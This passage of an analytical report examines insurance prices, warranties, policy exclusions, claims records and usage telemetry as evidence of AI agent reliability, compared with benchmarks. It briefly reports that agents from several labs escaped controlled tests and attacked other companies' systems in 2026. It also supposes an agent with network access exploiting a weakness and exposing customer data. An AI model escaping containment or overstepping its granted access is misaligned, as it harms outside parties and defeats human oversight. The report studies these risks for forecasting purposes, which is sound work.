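Trout and colleagues argue that tests have two advantages over claims data, even where claims exist. Two agents built on the same model can fail in very different ways, and tests show differences that an industry average hides. Tests also measure the current version, while claims data may be out of date. Both points are right, but tests can still miss rare failures. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories. Even if they had passed every one, and the tests had resembled ordinary conversations, the true failure rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,950. A tester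 would need about 60,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure that happens once in 20,000.

The ElevenLabs tests were also a form of red teaming, which finds weaknesses faster but doesn't measure how often ordinary customers will meet them. Suppose attacks on the shop's agent succeed 2% of the time in testing. The insurer still has to guess how many real conversations contain such an attack and how many successful attacks lead to a claim. If it guesses one in 1,000 and one in ten, it should expect two claims per million conversations. If attacks turn out to be ten times as common, it should expect 20.

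### Why the price cannot confirm the test

AIUC's other founder, Rajiv Dattani, says red teaming creates a "massive pool of synthetic data" that insurers can put straight into their pricing models. He was speaking in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host has invested in AIUC.

If an insurer bases its premium on a test result, any error in the test carries over to the premium. Suppose the shop's simulated customers write clearly but its real customers don't, and the agent makes a costly mistake once in 3,000 conversations instead of the once in 10,000 found in the test. The insurer charges $400,000 when it should have charged $1.3 million. Because the low premium was calculated from the test result, it gives a forecaster no additional evidence that the agent is reliable.

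The premium can still be useful if the tests are private, because it gives outsiders a rough idea of results they haven't seen. But outsiders can't learn from it whether those results predict failures in real use. The insurer has a reason to choose tests carefully because its own money is at risk, but it can't check its choice until claims arrive.

Critics also worry about who controls the tests. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and prices the insurance. Mindgard reports that Lenny Zeltser, a security expert, has compared this with the way companies pay credit agencies to rate them, which many people blame for inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they earn less if the agents they insure cause losses. That is a real incentive, though it works slowly, since the fees come in immediately and the claims may take years. (Mindgard sells security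 testing for AI, so it has its own interest in how companies assess agents.)

Munich Re's method may be less circular than AIUC's. A fraud detector's record with paying customers is evidence from actual use, and a forecaster could learn something from a price based on it that no benchmark shows. If Munich Re used test-set results instead, its method has the same problem.

Claims would eventually make insurance prices a source of evidence beyond the tests. If agents with a certain test score cost insurers more than expected, insurers should raise the price for that score. This could take a long time. Under the credibility rule that would give Waymo's nine claims a weight of 9%, an insurer with ten claims for AI agents would still base 90% of its estimate on tests. Armilla could provide evidence sooner by publishing how often it pays out on its warranties. Under the 2024 term sheet, Armilla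 warrants only the accuracy and effectiveness of its own assessment, so each payment for underperformance would mean its test had failed to predict the model's behavior.

### Pricing from a record of what the agent did

Xu and colleagues base the price on the agent's action log, a record of every file it read, command it ran and message it sent. Their method sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting and making payments, then scores each action on five things: whether anyone can undo it, how much it could affect, how uncertain its outcome is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly an investigator could blame the agent for the result. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file adds no risk. The method combines the average score with the worst ones into a risk score for the whole task.

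Fixed rules then turn that score into money, using the customer's assets and the terms of the policy:

*expected claim = probability of a loss × share attributable to the agent × insurer's share × average payment after the deductible and limit*

If the four terms are 2%, 0.8, 0.9 and $50,000, the expected claim is $720.

With this pricing method, the average gap between price and expected loss on 25,000 simulated tasks was $569, compared with $17,700 when every customer of a product paid the same price. Much of the improvement comes from how the researchers built the simulation. The rules that produced the "true" losses used the same logs and customer details as the prices. If the simulation sets the cost of a deleted database at $200,000 for a financial company, a price based on the same assumption will be close to the loss, even if real companies usually restore a backup for $5,000. Charging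 everyone the same price is also an easy method to beat.

A second test used 1,000 logs from real coding tasks. The researchers set prices using data that excluded one type of customer, then applied those prices to that type. Errors fell by 93% for coding businesses, from $4,067 to $271, and by 69% for financial businesses, which accounted for only 41 of the logs. Although the logs recorded real actions, the researchers still used the rules to assign dollar losses.

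Experts reviewed 300 of the loss labels and accepted 295 without changes, which suggests that the rules are sensible. But people asked to approve a figure may accept one they would not have chosen themselves, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review does not confirm the size of the losses. They based the dollar amounts on 31 public incidents, which are probably worse than typical failures because small ones rarely make the news.

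The best evidence from real behaviour is much less impressive. On 5,000 logs of coding tasks, the risk score had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.637, which means it would rate a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success about 64% of the time. A coin toss would do so 50% of the time. A simple statistical model based only on which tools the agent used did slightly better, at 0.658, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tool calls reached 0.676. Xu and colleagues prefer their own score because an insurer can explain it to a customer who disputes a price or a claim.

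Even a perfect score on this test would not measure financial losses, because a coding agent can fail its task without costing anyone money, as when a programmer throws away a patch that doesn't work. No simulation can show how often real failures lead to claims, how much customers lose, or how many of them would lose money at the same time. Insurers will need data from closed claims for that, and Xu and colleagues say their results are not final insurance rates.

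Logs from customers' daily work would still depend less on benchmarks than test scores do. An insurer that collected them along with claims could learn which actions come before expensive mistakes. The method requires an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, so that past tasks resemble future ones. Xu and colleagues do not consider it suitable for pricing insurance for general-purpose agents.

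### Copyright promises and promises of correct work

The best-known promises from AI sellers themselves concern copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers if a copyright owner sues them for using its Copilot assistants or their output, and to pay any settlement or judgment. The promise covers only customers who left the built-in safeguards and filters on. Google and OpenAI announced similar indemnities within a few months.

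These copyright indemnities could cost a great deal, but they are almost no evidence of whether the software works correctly. A copyright owner might have a claim if Copilot reproduces a page of a novel perfectly, but not if it adds up a column of figures wrongly. Microsoft could halve Copilot's factual errors without changing what it expects to pay under the indemnity. The promise is better evidence that Microsoft's lawyers expected to win most cases, or that its engineers trusted the filters to block copied text.

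The largest legal losses may have nothing to do with a product's performance. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors who had sued it over pirated copies of half a million books. The case concerned how the company had obtained the books, so customers could learn little from it about how often Claude makes mistakes.

Some sellers of AI agents tie their income to results instead. When Intercom launched Fin, its customer service agent, in 2023, it charged $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolved. On a million conversations, Intercom would earn $594,000 if Fin resolved 60% and $495,000 if it resolved 50%. Intercom therefore had a financial reason to make Fin more capable at work for real customers.

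But Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer said the answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help, so a wrong answer could still count. If the shop had used an agent on those terms, and the agent had told a customer that a sofa came with a lifetime right of return, the customer would have left happy, the agent's seller would have earned 99 cents, and the shop would have lost $6,000. Per-outcome prices give sellers much less reason to avoid convincing errors than to avoid failures that customers notice straight away.

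A money-back guarantee has a similar weakness because the seller can lose no more than it charged. Standard software contracts typically make no promise of accuracy, exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. If the shop pays $50,000 a year for its agent and the agent's mistakes cost it $320,000, the shop would recover at most $50,000 under such a cap, and possibly nothing. Armilla's 2024 warranty was also capped at one year's cost, but it made a refund much easier to claim.

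MKIII sells credit unions a model for predicting loan defaults, with a warranty that compensates for verified losses if the model's accuracy falls below the thresholds that Armilla tested. Because an insurer backs the warranty, it is better evidence of Armilla's assessment than of MKIII's own confidence. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* lists Chaucer and the reinsurer Greenlight Re among the backers of Armilla's warranties.

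A seller that makes such a promise without special cover would be risking more of its own money, perhaps without realising it. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises AI companies to check whether their ordinary technology liability policy excludes obligations they have taken on by contract. Armilla sells the alternative, but its warning matters to anyone who treats a guarantee as evidence of reliability. If a start-up believes its insurer will pay when the product fails, its promise is weak evidence that it trusts the product. Customers may also be unable to make either the insurer or the start-up pay.

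## Policies that exclude AI

While specialist insurers were starting to sell cover for AI, many of the largest American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude it from their ordinary business policies. These exclusions don't necessarily mean that AI fails too often to insure, because insurers have several other reasons to exclude it, most of which have little to do with how often it fails.

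### What the exclusions remove

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance pays when somebody sues a business over an injury or damaged property. Coverage A of a standard policy is for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B is for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and invasion of privacy. Most insurers build these policies from standard wording that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts.

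Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional endorsements (clauses that change a standard policy) that exclude generative AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents, describes the coverage each one removes.

| Form | Type of cover | What it removes if generative AI is the cause |
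|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage |

ISO defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. Trout and colleagues point out that this definition covers both a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that plans and acts on its own. It also doesn't mention quality, so the forms remove cover for the most and least reliable systems alike.

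The forms would hardly affect the shop whose agent promised a lifetime right of return on a sofa, because that mistake caused a purely financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover anyway. If the agent had told a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes had injured the customer, the shop's policy might have paid, unless the insurer had added CG 40 47.

W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including professional liability, fiduciary liability, and directors' and officers' liability, which covers managers sued by investors or others. The exclusion removes cover for claims involving "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", generative or not. Carrier Management reports that it also applies when a business fails to notice that somebody else's content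 came from AI.

The word "alleged" matters because the person suing only has to assert that AI was involved, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). If an accountant gives bad tax advice and used AI only to tidy the wording of the letter, the insurer could try to refuse the claim even though the AI worked correctly.

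### Forms, filings and policies in use

Headlines about insurers "excluding AI" can refer to different steps. When ISO publishes an exclusion form, insurers gain the option of using it. When an insurer files the form with a state regulator, it is asking for permission to use it. The customer loses cover only when the insurer adds the form to their policy.

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April report by The Information, a technology news site, that state regulators had approved over 80% of insurers' requests. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* names Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers among the applicants and says Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests.

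The 80% is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Some exclusions also don't appear in filings. Insurers in the "surplus lines" market, which covers unusual risks, generally don't need a regulator's approval for their wording, and some of them already exclude AI.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) has the best public figure for actual use, 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force in August. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported similar findings a month later. The United States has about six million businesses with employees. If half of them have general liability insurance and each record is one policy, fewer than one policy in 1,000 had the exclusion. The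 real share could be much higher, since the count may cover only part of the market.

Adoption has been slower than some people expected. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI liability cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the ISO forms immediately. But in September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Carrier Management that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quoted Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, as saying that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it.

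A widely reproduced table makes insurers' retreat from AI look larger than it is. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of insurance and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. CSIS presents the table as showing insurers' withdrawal, but many of those combinations were never covered. A cyber policy, for example, doesn't pay for discrimination in hiring, whether or not a computer made the decision. The table also came out before the ISO forms took effect.

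### Five reasons to refuse

Each possible reason for excluding AI should lead to a different kind of exclusion, and to a different set of conditions for restoring cover.

| Reason | Exclusions it predicts | What should bring cover back |
|---|---|---|
| AI fails often | Aimed at the worst systems and uses, in policies with the most AI claims | Fewer failures |
| Insurers don't know how often it fails | Broad, with no distinction between good and bad systems | Test results and claims records |
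| One fault could cause many losses | Aimed at shared models, with separate small losses still covered | More capital, government support or a wider variety of models |
| The law is unsettled | Broadest where claims depend on untested legal questions | Court rulings and new laws |
| Insurers want to end silent coverage | In older policies, alongside new ones that name AI and charge for it | A separate premium |

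Only the first reason implies that AI is unreliable, and it is rarely enough to make an insurer refuse. Cars crash often, but insurers cover them because they know roughly how often crashes happen and how much they cost. If AI failed frequently and predictably, most insurers would charge a high price, and would refuse only if nobody was willing to pay it.

### Claims and lawsuits

Insurers have not yet seen many claims for AI failures. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but that AI isn't among the top 20 causes of loss in its claims data. Allianz thinks the confirmed losses are "just the tip of the iceberg", because insurers record many AI losses as cyber, product liability or directors' liability claims. If so, insurers can't see most of their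 AI losses, which suggests that they exclude AI more out of uncertainty than from a considered judgement that it fails too often.

American lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo figures reported by Carrier Management. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2%. Most of these claims concern how companies built their AI or what data they used, so a company could lose such a case even if its model had never made a mistake for a customer.

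*Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits that found a similar pattern, with deepfakes and copyright suits the most prominent sources of harm. A deepfake that persuades an employee to send money to a criminal does harm by working as the criminal intended. Businesses that use AI in their own work, which are the ones most affected by exclusions in ordinary policies, barely appeared in the data. Their failures may be less visible, because a company that refunds an unhappy customer has no reason to publicize it.

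Insurers got a much more direct reason to worry about AI's behaviour in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had got out of controlled tests and attacked other companies' systems. Most cyber insurers responded by clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI rather than by adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE said that its cyber policies would still pay if an AI-related event led to a conventional cyber incident, and Beazley said it was developing new cover. This suggests that exclusions don't simply follow failures, since cyber insurers would then have been the first to add them.

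The incidents caused no reported damage, so it's unclear whether insurers would react the same way to an expensive one. They did expose a gap in the wording of cyber policies, which usually pay after a security event, such as a break-in. A company might give an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent might exploit one and expose customers' data. The insurer and the company could then disagree about whether the policy applies, because there was no outside hacker and the agent had permission to be on the network.

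### Incidents per unit of use

AIUC estimates that AI incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. If insurers excluded AI because it was unreliable, exclusions should have become less common as the failure rate fell.

Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and one of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages reports in a public database, figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about misuse of their systems, and lawsuits. The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, messages sent, the amount of text models process, and what businesses spend on access to models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77, which is growth of about 100% a year, and the usage index had reached 19.26, or about 350% a year. Dividing one by the other gives:

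*3.77 / 19.26 = 0.196*

Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. Leaving out any one data source gives a figure between 11% and 31%, so no single source is responsible for the fall.

All the sources could still be biased in the same direction. For the true rate of incidents to have stayed the same, the share that people report would have had to fall by about four-fifths. That is a big drop, but Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI mistakes have become less newsworthy. They also warn that businesses hide failures to protect their reputations, that three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend, and that some 2023 data are missing. The usage figures may also be too high, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question.

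The incident index also counts accounts that Anthropic banned and harmful content that OpenAI removed, which aren't failures. Both counts can rise because a company has become better at catching misuse. The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both incidents and usage shows much less improvement than the full index, which fell by an average of 56% a year. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by about 12%.

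AIUC also has a commercial interest in the result, because a falling incident rate makes agents look insurable. But the paper explains its methods and uncertainties in detail. Usage has also grown so fast that the direction of the trend is probably right, though the 80% figure is much less certain.

Insurers filed for exclusions in large numbers soon after this apparent improvement. That counts against the idea that they were reacting to a rising failure rate, but their decision could still have been rational, because the amount an insurer pays depends on the total number of failures. Suppose a shop's agent handled 100,000 conversations in 2023 and made a costly mistake in one of every 10,000. If its use and error rate had followed the two indexes, by 2025 it would have handled 1.9 million conversations and made a costly mistake in one of every 51,000. The agent would have been five times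 as reliable, but its costly mistakes would have risen from 10 to 38. General liability premiums usually depend on a business's sales or payroll, so the insurer might have received no extra money to cover the additional mistakes.

### Whether the worst losses are growing

Failures could also become rarer but more expensive. If the average incident cost five times as much in 2025 as in 2023, the expected loss per use would have been about the same, despite the 80% fall in the failure rate.

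Trout and colleagues argue that the worst losses are growing. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which CSIS says cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google because Google's AI search feature had made false claims about the company. CSIS values that case at $110 million. By 2026, families had brought a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues expect that each could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

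These examples are weak evidence that a typical failure has become more serious. The $110 million is what the solar company claims, and Google may pay much less or nothing. The largest loss also tends to grow simply because there are more incidents. Suppose one incident in 1,000 costs more than $10 million, and this rate never changes. The chance of at least one such loss is then 9.5% in a year with 100 incidents and 31% in a year with 377.

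A better argument for expecting worse losses is that businesses now let AI do more. An agent that can delete a database or move money can cause damage that a chatbot can't. An insurer must hold much more capital to cover even a small chance of a very large claim, so it may refuse a risk that has become safer on average. Its refusal then reflects the worst case and gives a forecaster very little evidence about how often an agent gets ordinary tasks wrong.

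### What underwriters know

Insurers' own statements better fit the second explanation, that they don't know how often AI fails. In its filing, AIG called generative AI a "wide-ranging technology" and said claims would probably increase. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks at all.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, surveyed its members in mid-2025 because it had no claims data on AI to study. The association's *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* reports 144 responses, 94% from underwriters. In this survey, which Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. Concern was moderate overall, though most expected exposure to grow. CIR Magazine's *LMA maps out AI loss scenarios*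 reports that underwriters saw the highest potential impact in professional indemnity insurance, which would pay if, for instance, a consultant passed on bad advice from an AI tool.

The respondents don't seem to think that AI is constantly going wrong. But the association said that most of their answers were based on "views and opinions rather than data", and that insurers often couldn't tell whether a client was using AI. An underwriter who doesn't know that can't judge how well the client manages AI, so the survey is better evidence of how little underwriters knew than of how well businesses were managing AI. It also covers the London market, while the exclusions have mostly come from American insurers.

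The ISO forms exclude all generative AI, which is what we would expect if insurers don't know which systems fail most. An insurer that knew could exclude those systems and cover the rest. The insurers that do cover AI by name, such as Munich Re and Armilla's backers, often test a system first. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's survey, the only actuaries who refused cover were likewise working with a vague probability.

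CSIS cites the Geneva Association's finding that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable, but it is inconsistent about which three. Both its summary and its detailed discussion list the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know more than insurers about their own AI. The third item is the frequency of losses in the summary, but the average size of a loss in the detailed discussion. This leaves unclear whether insurers are more worried about how often AI fails or about how much a failure costs.

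### One fault, many claims

The largest possible loss is hard to limit because many businesses depend on the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for over 80% of business use, so at least one of them must have more than 26%. If an insurer has 10,000 customers who use AI and are typical of the market, a fault at that provider could affect more than 2,600 of them at once.

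Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake by one provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses". If that were insurers' only concern, they could exclude faults in the underlying model, or cap the total they would pay for any one fault, and still cover a shop's isolated mistakes. Claims Journal reports that some cyber insurers are discussing exclusions of this kind. The ISO forms go much further than that concern requires, because they would also exclude injuries caused by a model that a single company had trained for itself and nobody else used.

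Correlated loss therefore explains why insurers are nervous about AI, and probably why specialist policies have low limits, but it doesn't explain why the standard exclusions are so broad.

### Unsettled law and silent coverage

The broadest exclusions have appeared in policies where the outcome depends heavily on legal arguments. The law firm Fenwick finds in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that "absolute" exclusions like Berkley's are concentrated in insurance for directors, employment disputes and managers of benefit plans, while cyber policies have changed least. We would expect this pattern if insurers were reacting to legal uncertainty. When investors sue a company for exaggerating what its AI can do, or a rejected applicant sues over a hiring tool, the cost depends on what judges decide companies owe to investors and applicants, and one ruling can change that for every customer an insurer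 has.

Nobody knows how courts will interpret the exclusions either. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of an AI vision system that wrongly passes thousands of defective products on a production line. Whether this falls under ISO's definition could depend on whether a "pass" verdict counts as creating a response. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that no leading case had yet settled such questions.

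Insurers' wish to end silent coverage, which had already cost them money over cyberattacks, best explains when and how the exclusions appeared. ISO released its forms together on a scheduled date, as optional additions to existing policies, while specialist insurers were launching policies that cover AI by name. The head of AI insurance at Munich Re, which sells such policies, expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand" from customers who want their cover back. An insurer that thought AI was very reliable could still have excluded it from existing policies in order to charge for the cover separately.

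Insurers exclude AI for different reasons. ISO's forms mostly reflect that insurers don't know how often AI fails and want to end silent coverage, while legal uncertainty best explains Berkley's exclusion. There is least support for the idea that insurers exclude AI because it fails often. An exclusion is therefore very weak evidence that AI is unreliable, and no evidence about which systems are more reliable than others.

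### A correction or an overreaction

Trout and colleagues call the exclusions a "healthy market correction". An insurer that covers a growing risk without charging for it may eventually lose enough to abandon a whole type of insurance, which would hurt customers who don't use AI. Insurers also wrote their old policies on the assumption that mistakes would be independent, as employees' mistakes mostly are. Lam similarly argues that an underwriter who can't exclude AI might refuse to insure the business altogether. The exclusions also help forecasters, because customers who buy the cover back will pay a price specifically for AI risk.

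Critics mostly object to how much the exclusions remove. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Lathrop GPM expects insurers to deny more claims in which AI played only a small part. Fenwick adds that a business could hold four policies and find that each excludes a different part of the same loss. (Brokers and lawyers who represent policyholders have an interest in broad cover, much as insurers have an interest in narrow cover.)

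CSIS's main concern is that exclusions could slow the adoption of AI as effectively as strict regulation, because it argues that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were illegal. That is plausible for a hospital or an engineering firm whose customers insist on proof of insurance. But few policies seem to contain the exclusions so far, so this is still a prediction. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, when most insurance policies still didn't mention AI.

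The case for a correction is strongest when an insurer removes AI from an old policy and offers to cover it separately. It is much weaker for wording like Berkley's, which could leave the accountant uninsured for a mistake AI had nothing to do with. Competition may limit how far such wording spreads. McMullin expects some insurers to hesitate because aggressive exclusions make their policies harder to sell, and others to see an opportunity to cover AI for an extra premium.

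## Whether these signals arrive before benchmarks do

An insurer that excludes AI for lack of claims data will probably want some of that data before it offers cover again. Collecting it takes time, and the AI may have changed before there is enough to use.

### How many failures a record needs

A record with no failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. If an agent fails with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

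*p ≈ 3 / n*

An agent therefore has to complete about 30,000 tasks without a failure to show that it fails less than once in 10,000.

Even a good agent would often miss that standard. The invented shop's agent makes one costly mistake in 20,000 conversations, half the allowed rate. Over 30,000 conversations, it would make 1.5 mistakes on average and have only a 22% chance of making none. With 200,000 conversations, the shop could allow up to 12 mistakes and still show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000. The agent would have about a 79% chance of passing that test.

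The standard of 1,082 claims, under which Waymo's nine claims got so little weight, is much more demanding. It requires a 90% chance that the number of claims will fall within 5% of its true average. A count that averages *N* has a standard deviation of about √*N*, and 90% of results fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so:

*1.645 × √N = 0.05 × N, which gives N = (1.645 / 0.05)² = 1,082*

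If 1% of policies produce a claim each year, an insurer needs about 108,000 policy-years to collect 1,080 claims. With 5,000 policies, that would take nearly 22 years.

| What the record has to contain | Conversations needed | One shop, 1 million a year | 10,000 such shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes, to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 11 days | 2 minutes |
| At most 12 mistakes, to show the same | 200,000 | 73 days | 11 minutes |
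| 1,082 mistakes, at 1 in 20,000 | 21.6 million | 22 years | 19 hours |

A forecaster usually needs fewer than 1,082 claims. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether agents with poor test scores produce twice as many claims as agents with good ones. If the two groups do equal amounts of work, about 70 claims in total would give the insurer an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one claim per 100 policies a year, 70 claims would take 7,000 policy-years, which a large insurer could collect in a year or two.

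### From a mistake to a usable figure

The table counts mistakes from the moment they happen, but an insurer learns of them later. Suppose it sells one-year policies at a steady rate throughout 2026, so the last expires at the end of 2027. If the insurer then waits six months for late claims, it can review the full results in mid-2028. The losses in those results happened, on average, around the start of 2027, 18 months before the review.

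Actuaries can shorten the wait by estimating the claims still to come. If customers have historically reported 40% of claims within a year, an insurer with four claims after a year can expect ten in total. For AI agents, nobody knows that percentage yet. If it is 20%, the insurer should expect 20 in total.

Lawsuits take longer still, as with Merck's six-year dispute over NotPetya. The largest losses are usually the ones that go to court, so early figures tend to understate the average cost of a claim more than the number of claims.

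### Tenfold growth during a one-year policy

The most widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

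In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace has since quickened. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. Over a one-year policy, that is growth of:

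*2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10*

The horizon would have grown only 3.3-fold in a year at the old pace. Over the 18 months in the insurer's example, it would grow 32-fold at the new pace.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would put annual growth between about 8-fold and 13-fold. But a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be affected if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't test.

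In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that relationship held at every task length, a tenfold longer horizon would cut the odds of failure on a given task about sevenfold, not tenfold. If a model failed 10% of the time, its successor a year later would fail about 1.5% of the time. A failure rate estimated from the older model's claims would then be nearly seven times too high for the newer one.

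The true factor depends on the task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, whereas the shop's agent answers customers.

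Claims data also depend on how businesses use AI. If the shop keeps its old model, last year's claims are still relevant. If it switches to a new model every three months, its million conversations a year are split into four records with about 12 mistakes each. The 95% interval for 12 mistakes runs from 6 to 21, which is too wide to tell most versions apart. And if the shop gives each new model harder work, its claims may not fall at all. Trout and colleagues conclude that actuarial models will keep lagging behind AI, and that an insurer's stock of old claims will quickly lose its competitive value.

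### Why usage records can be faster than claims

The company that runs an AI system can often see failures long before an insurer does. Its servers or vehicles send back telemetry, which is a record of what the system did, from every customer at once. In the table, 10,000 shops produce as many mistakes in 19 hours as one shop produces in 22 years. Each record can include the software version, so the company can compare a new version with the old one while both are in use.

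Telemetry includes events that never become claims. Suppose a shop's software blocks 50 wrong refunds for every one that gets through. Tracking the blocked refunds provides 50 times as many events to study, so a change can be noticed much sooner. This works only if the ratio of blocked refunds to those that get through stays about the same. A new version might make half as many small errors but just as many expensive ones, and the blocked refunds would then make it look safer than it was.

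Getting data early also doesn't help if nobody notices the agent's mistakes. A log shows that an agent issued a $200 refund, but it may not show whether the customer was entitled to it. Claims arrive late, but by then somebody has usually established that there was a loss and how large it was.

Most of this information stays private. In Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, Joerg Proeve, an insurance adviser, writes that customers fear an insurer will use their internal data against them in a claim dispute. Insurers also have a reason not to look, because a customer may be able to sue an insurer that scans its system, finds a weakness and does nothing about it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers work with AI model suppliers to track customers' usage, and share incident data through a common database. Either step could give insurers current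 figures, but a forecaster would benefit only if insurers published some of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents data on how coding agents perform in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

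OpenAI's figures came out two days before METR's, so usage data doesn't have to arrive later than benchmarks. They also show much weaker performance. On METR's tasks, the best public models succeed half the time at work that takes an expert 27 hours, while OpenAI's agents fell just short of half on tasks about a tenth as long. The two sets of tasks differ, however. METR's have answers that a computer or a person can check, while everyday research is often less clearly defined.

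Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a larger gap. By Naam's estimate, the horizons implied by benchmarks at 80% success are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact multiples are doubtful because the benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, converted from models' scores on a general index of capability. The direction agrees with OpenAI's figures, and a forecaster who relied only on benchmarks would probably expect too much of agents in everyday work.

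### What reliability benchmarks can show

Benchmarks that directly measure reliability avoid some of these problems. Rabanser and colleagues used 12 measures, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To test robustness, they reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data the agent received, and made its tools fail 20% of the time. A robustness score is the success rate under those conditions divided by the success rate under normal conditions. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% therefore gets the same score, 0.9, as one that falls from 40% to 36%.

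Most models coped better with broken tools and changed formats than with reworded instructions.

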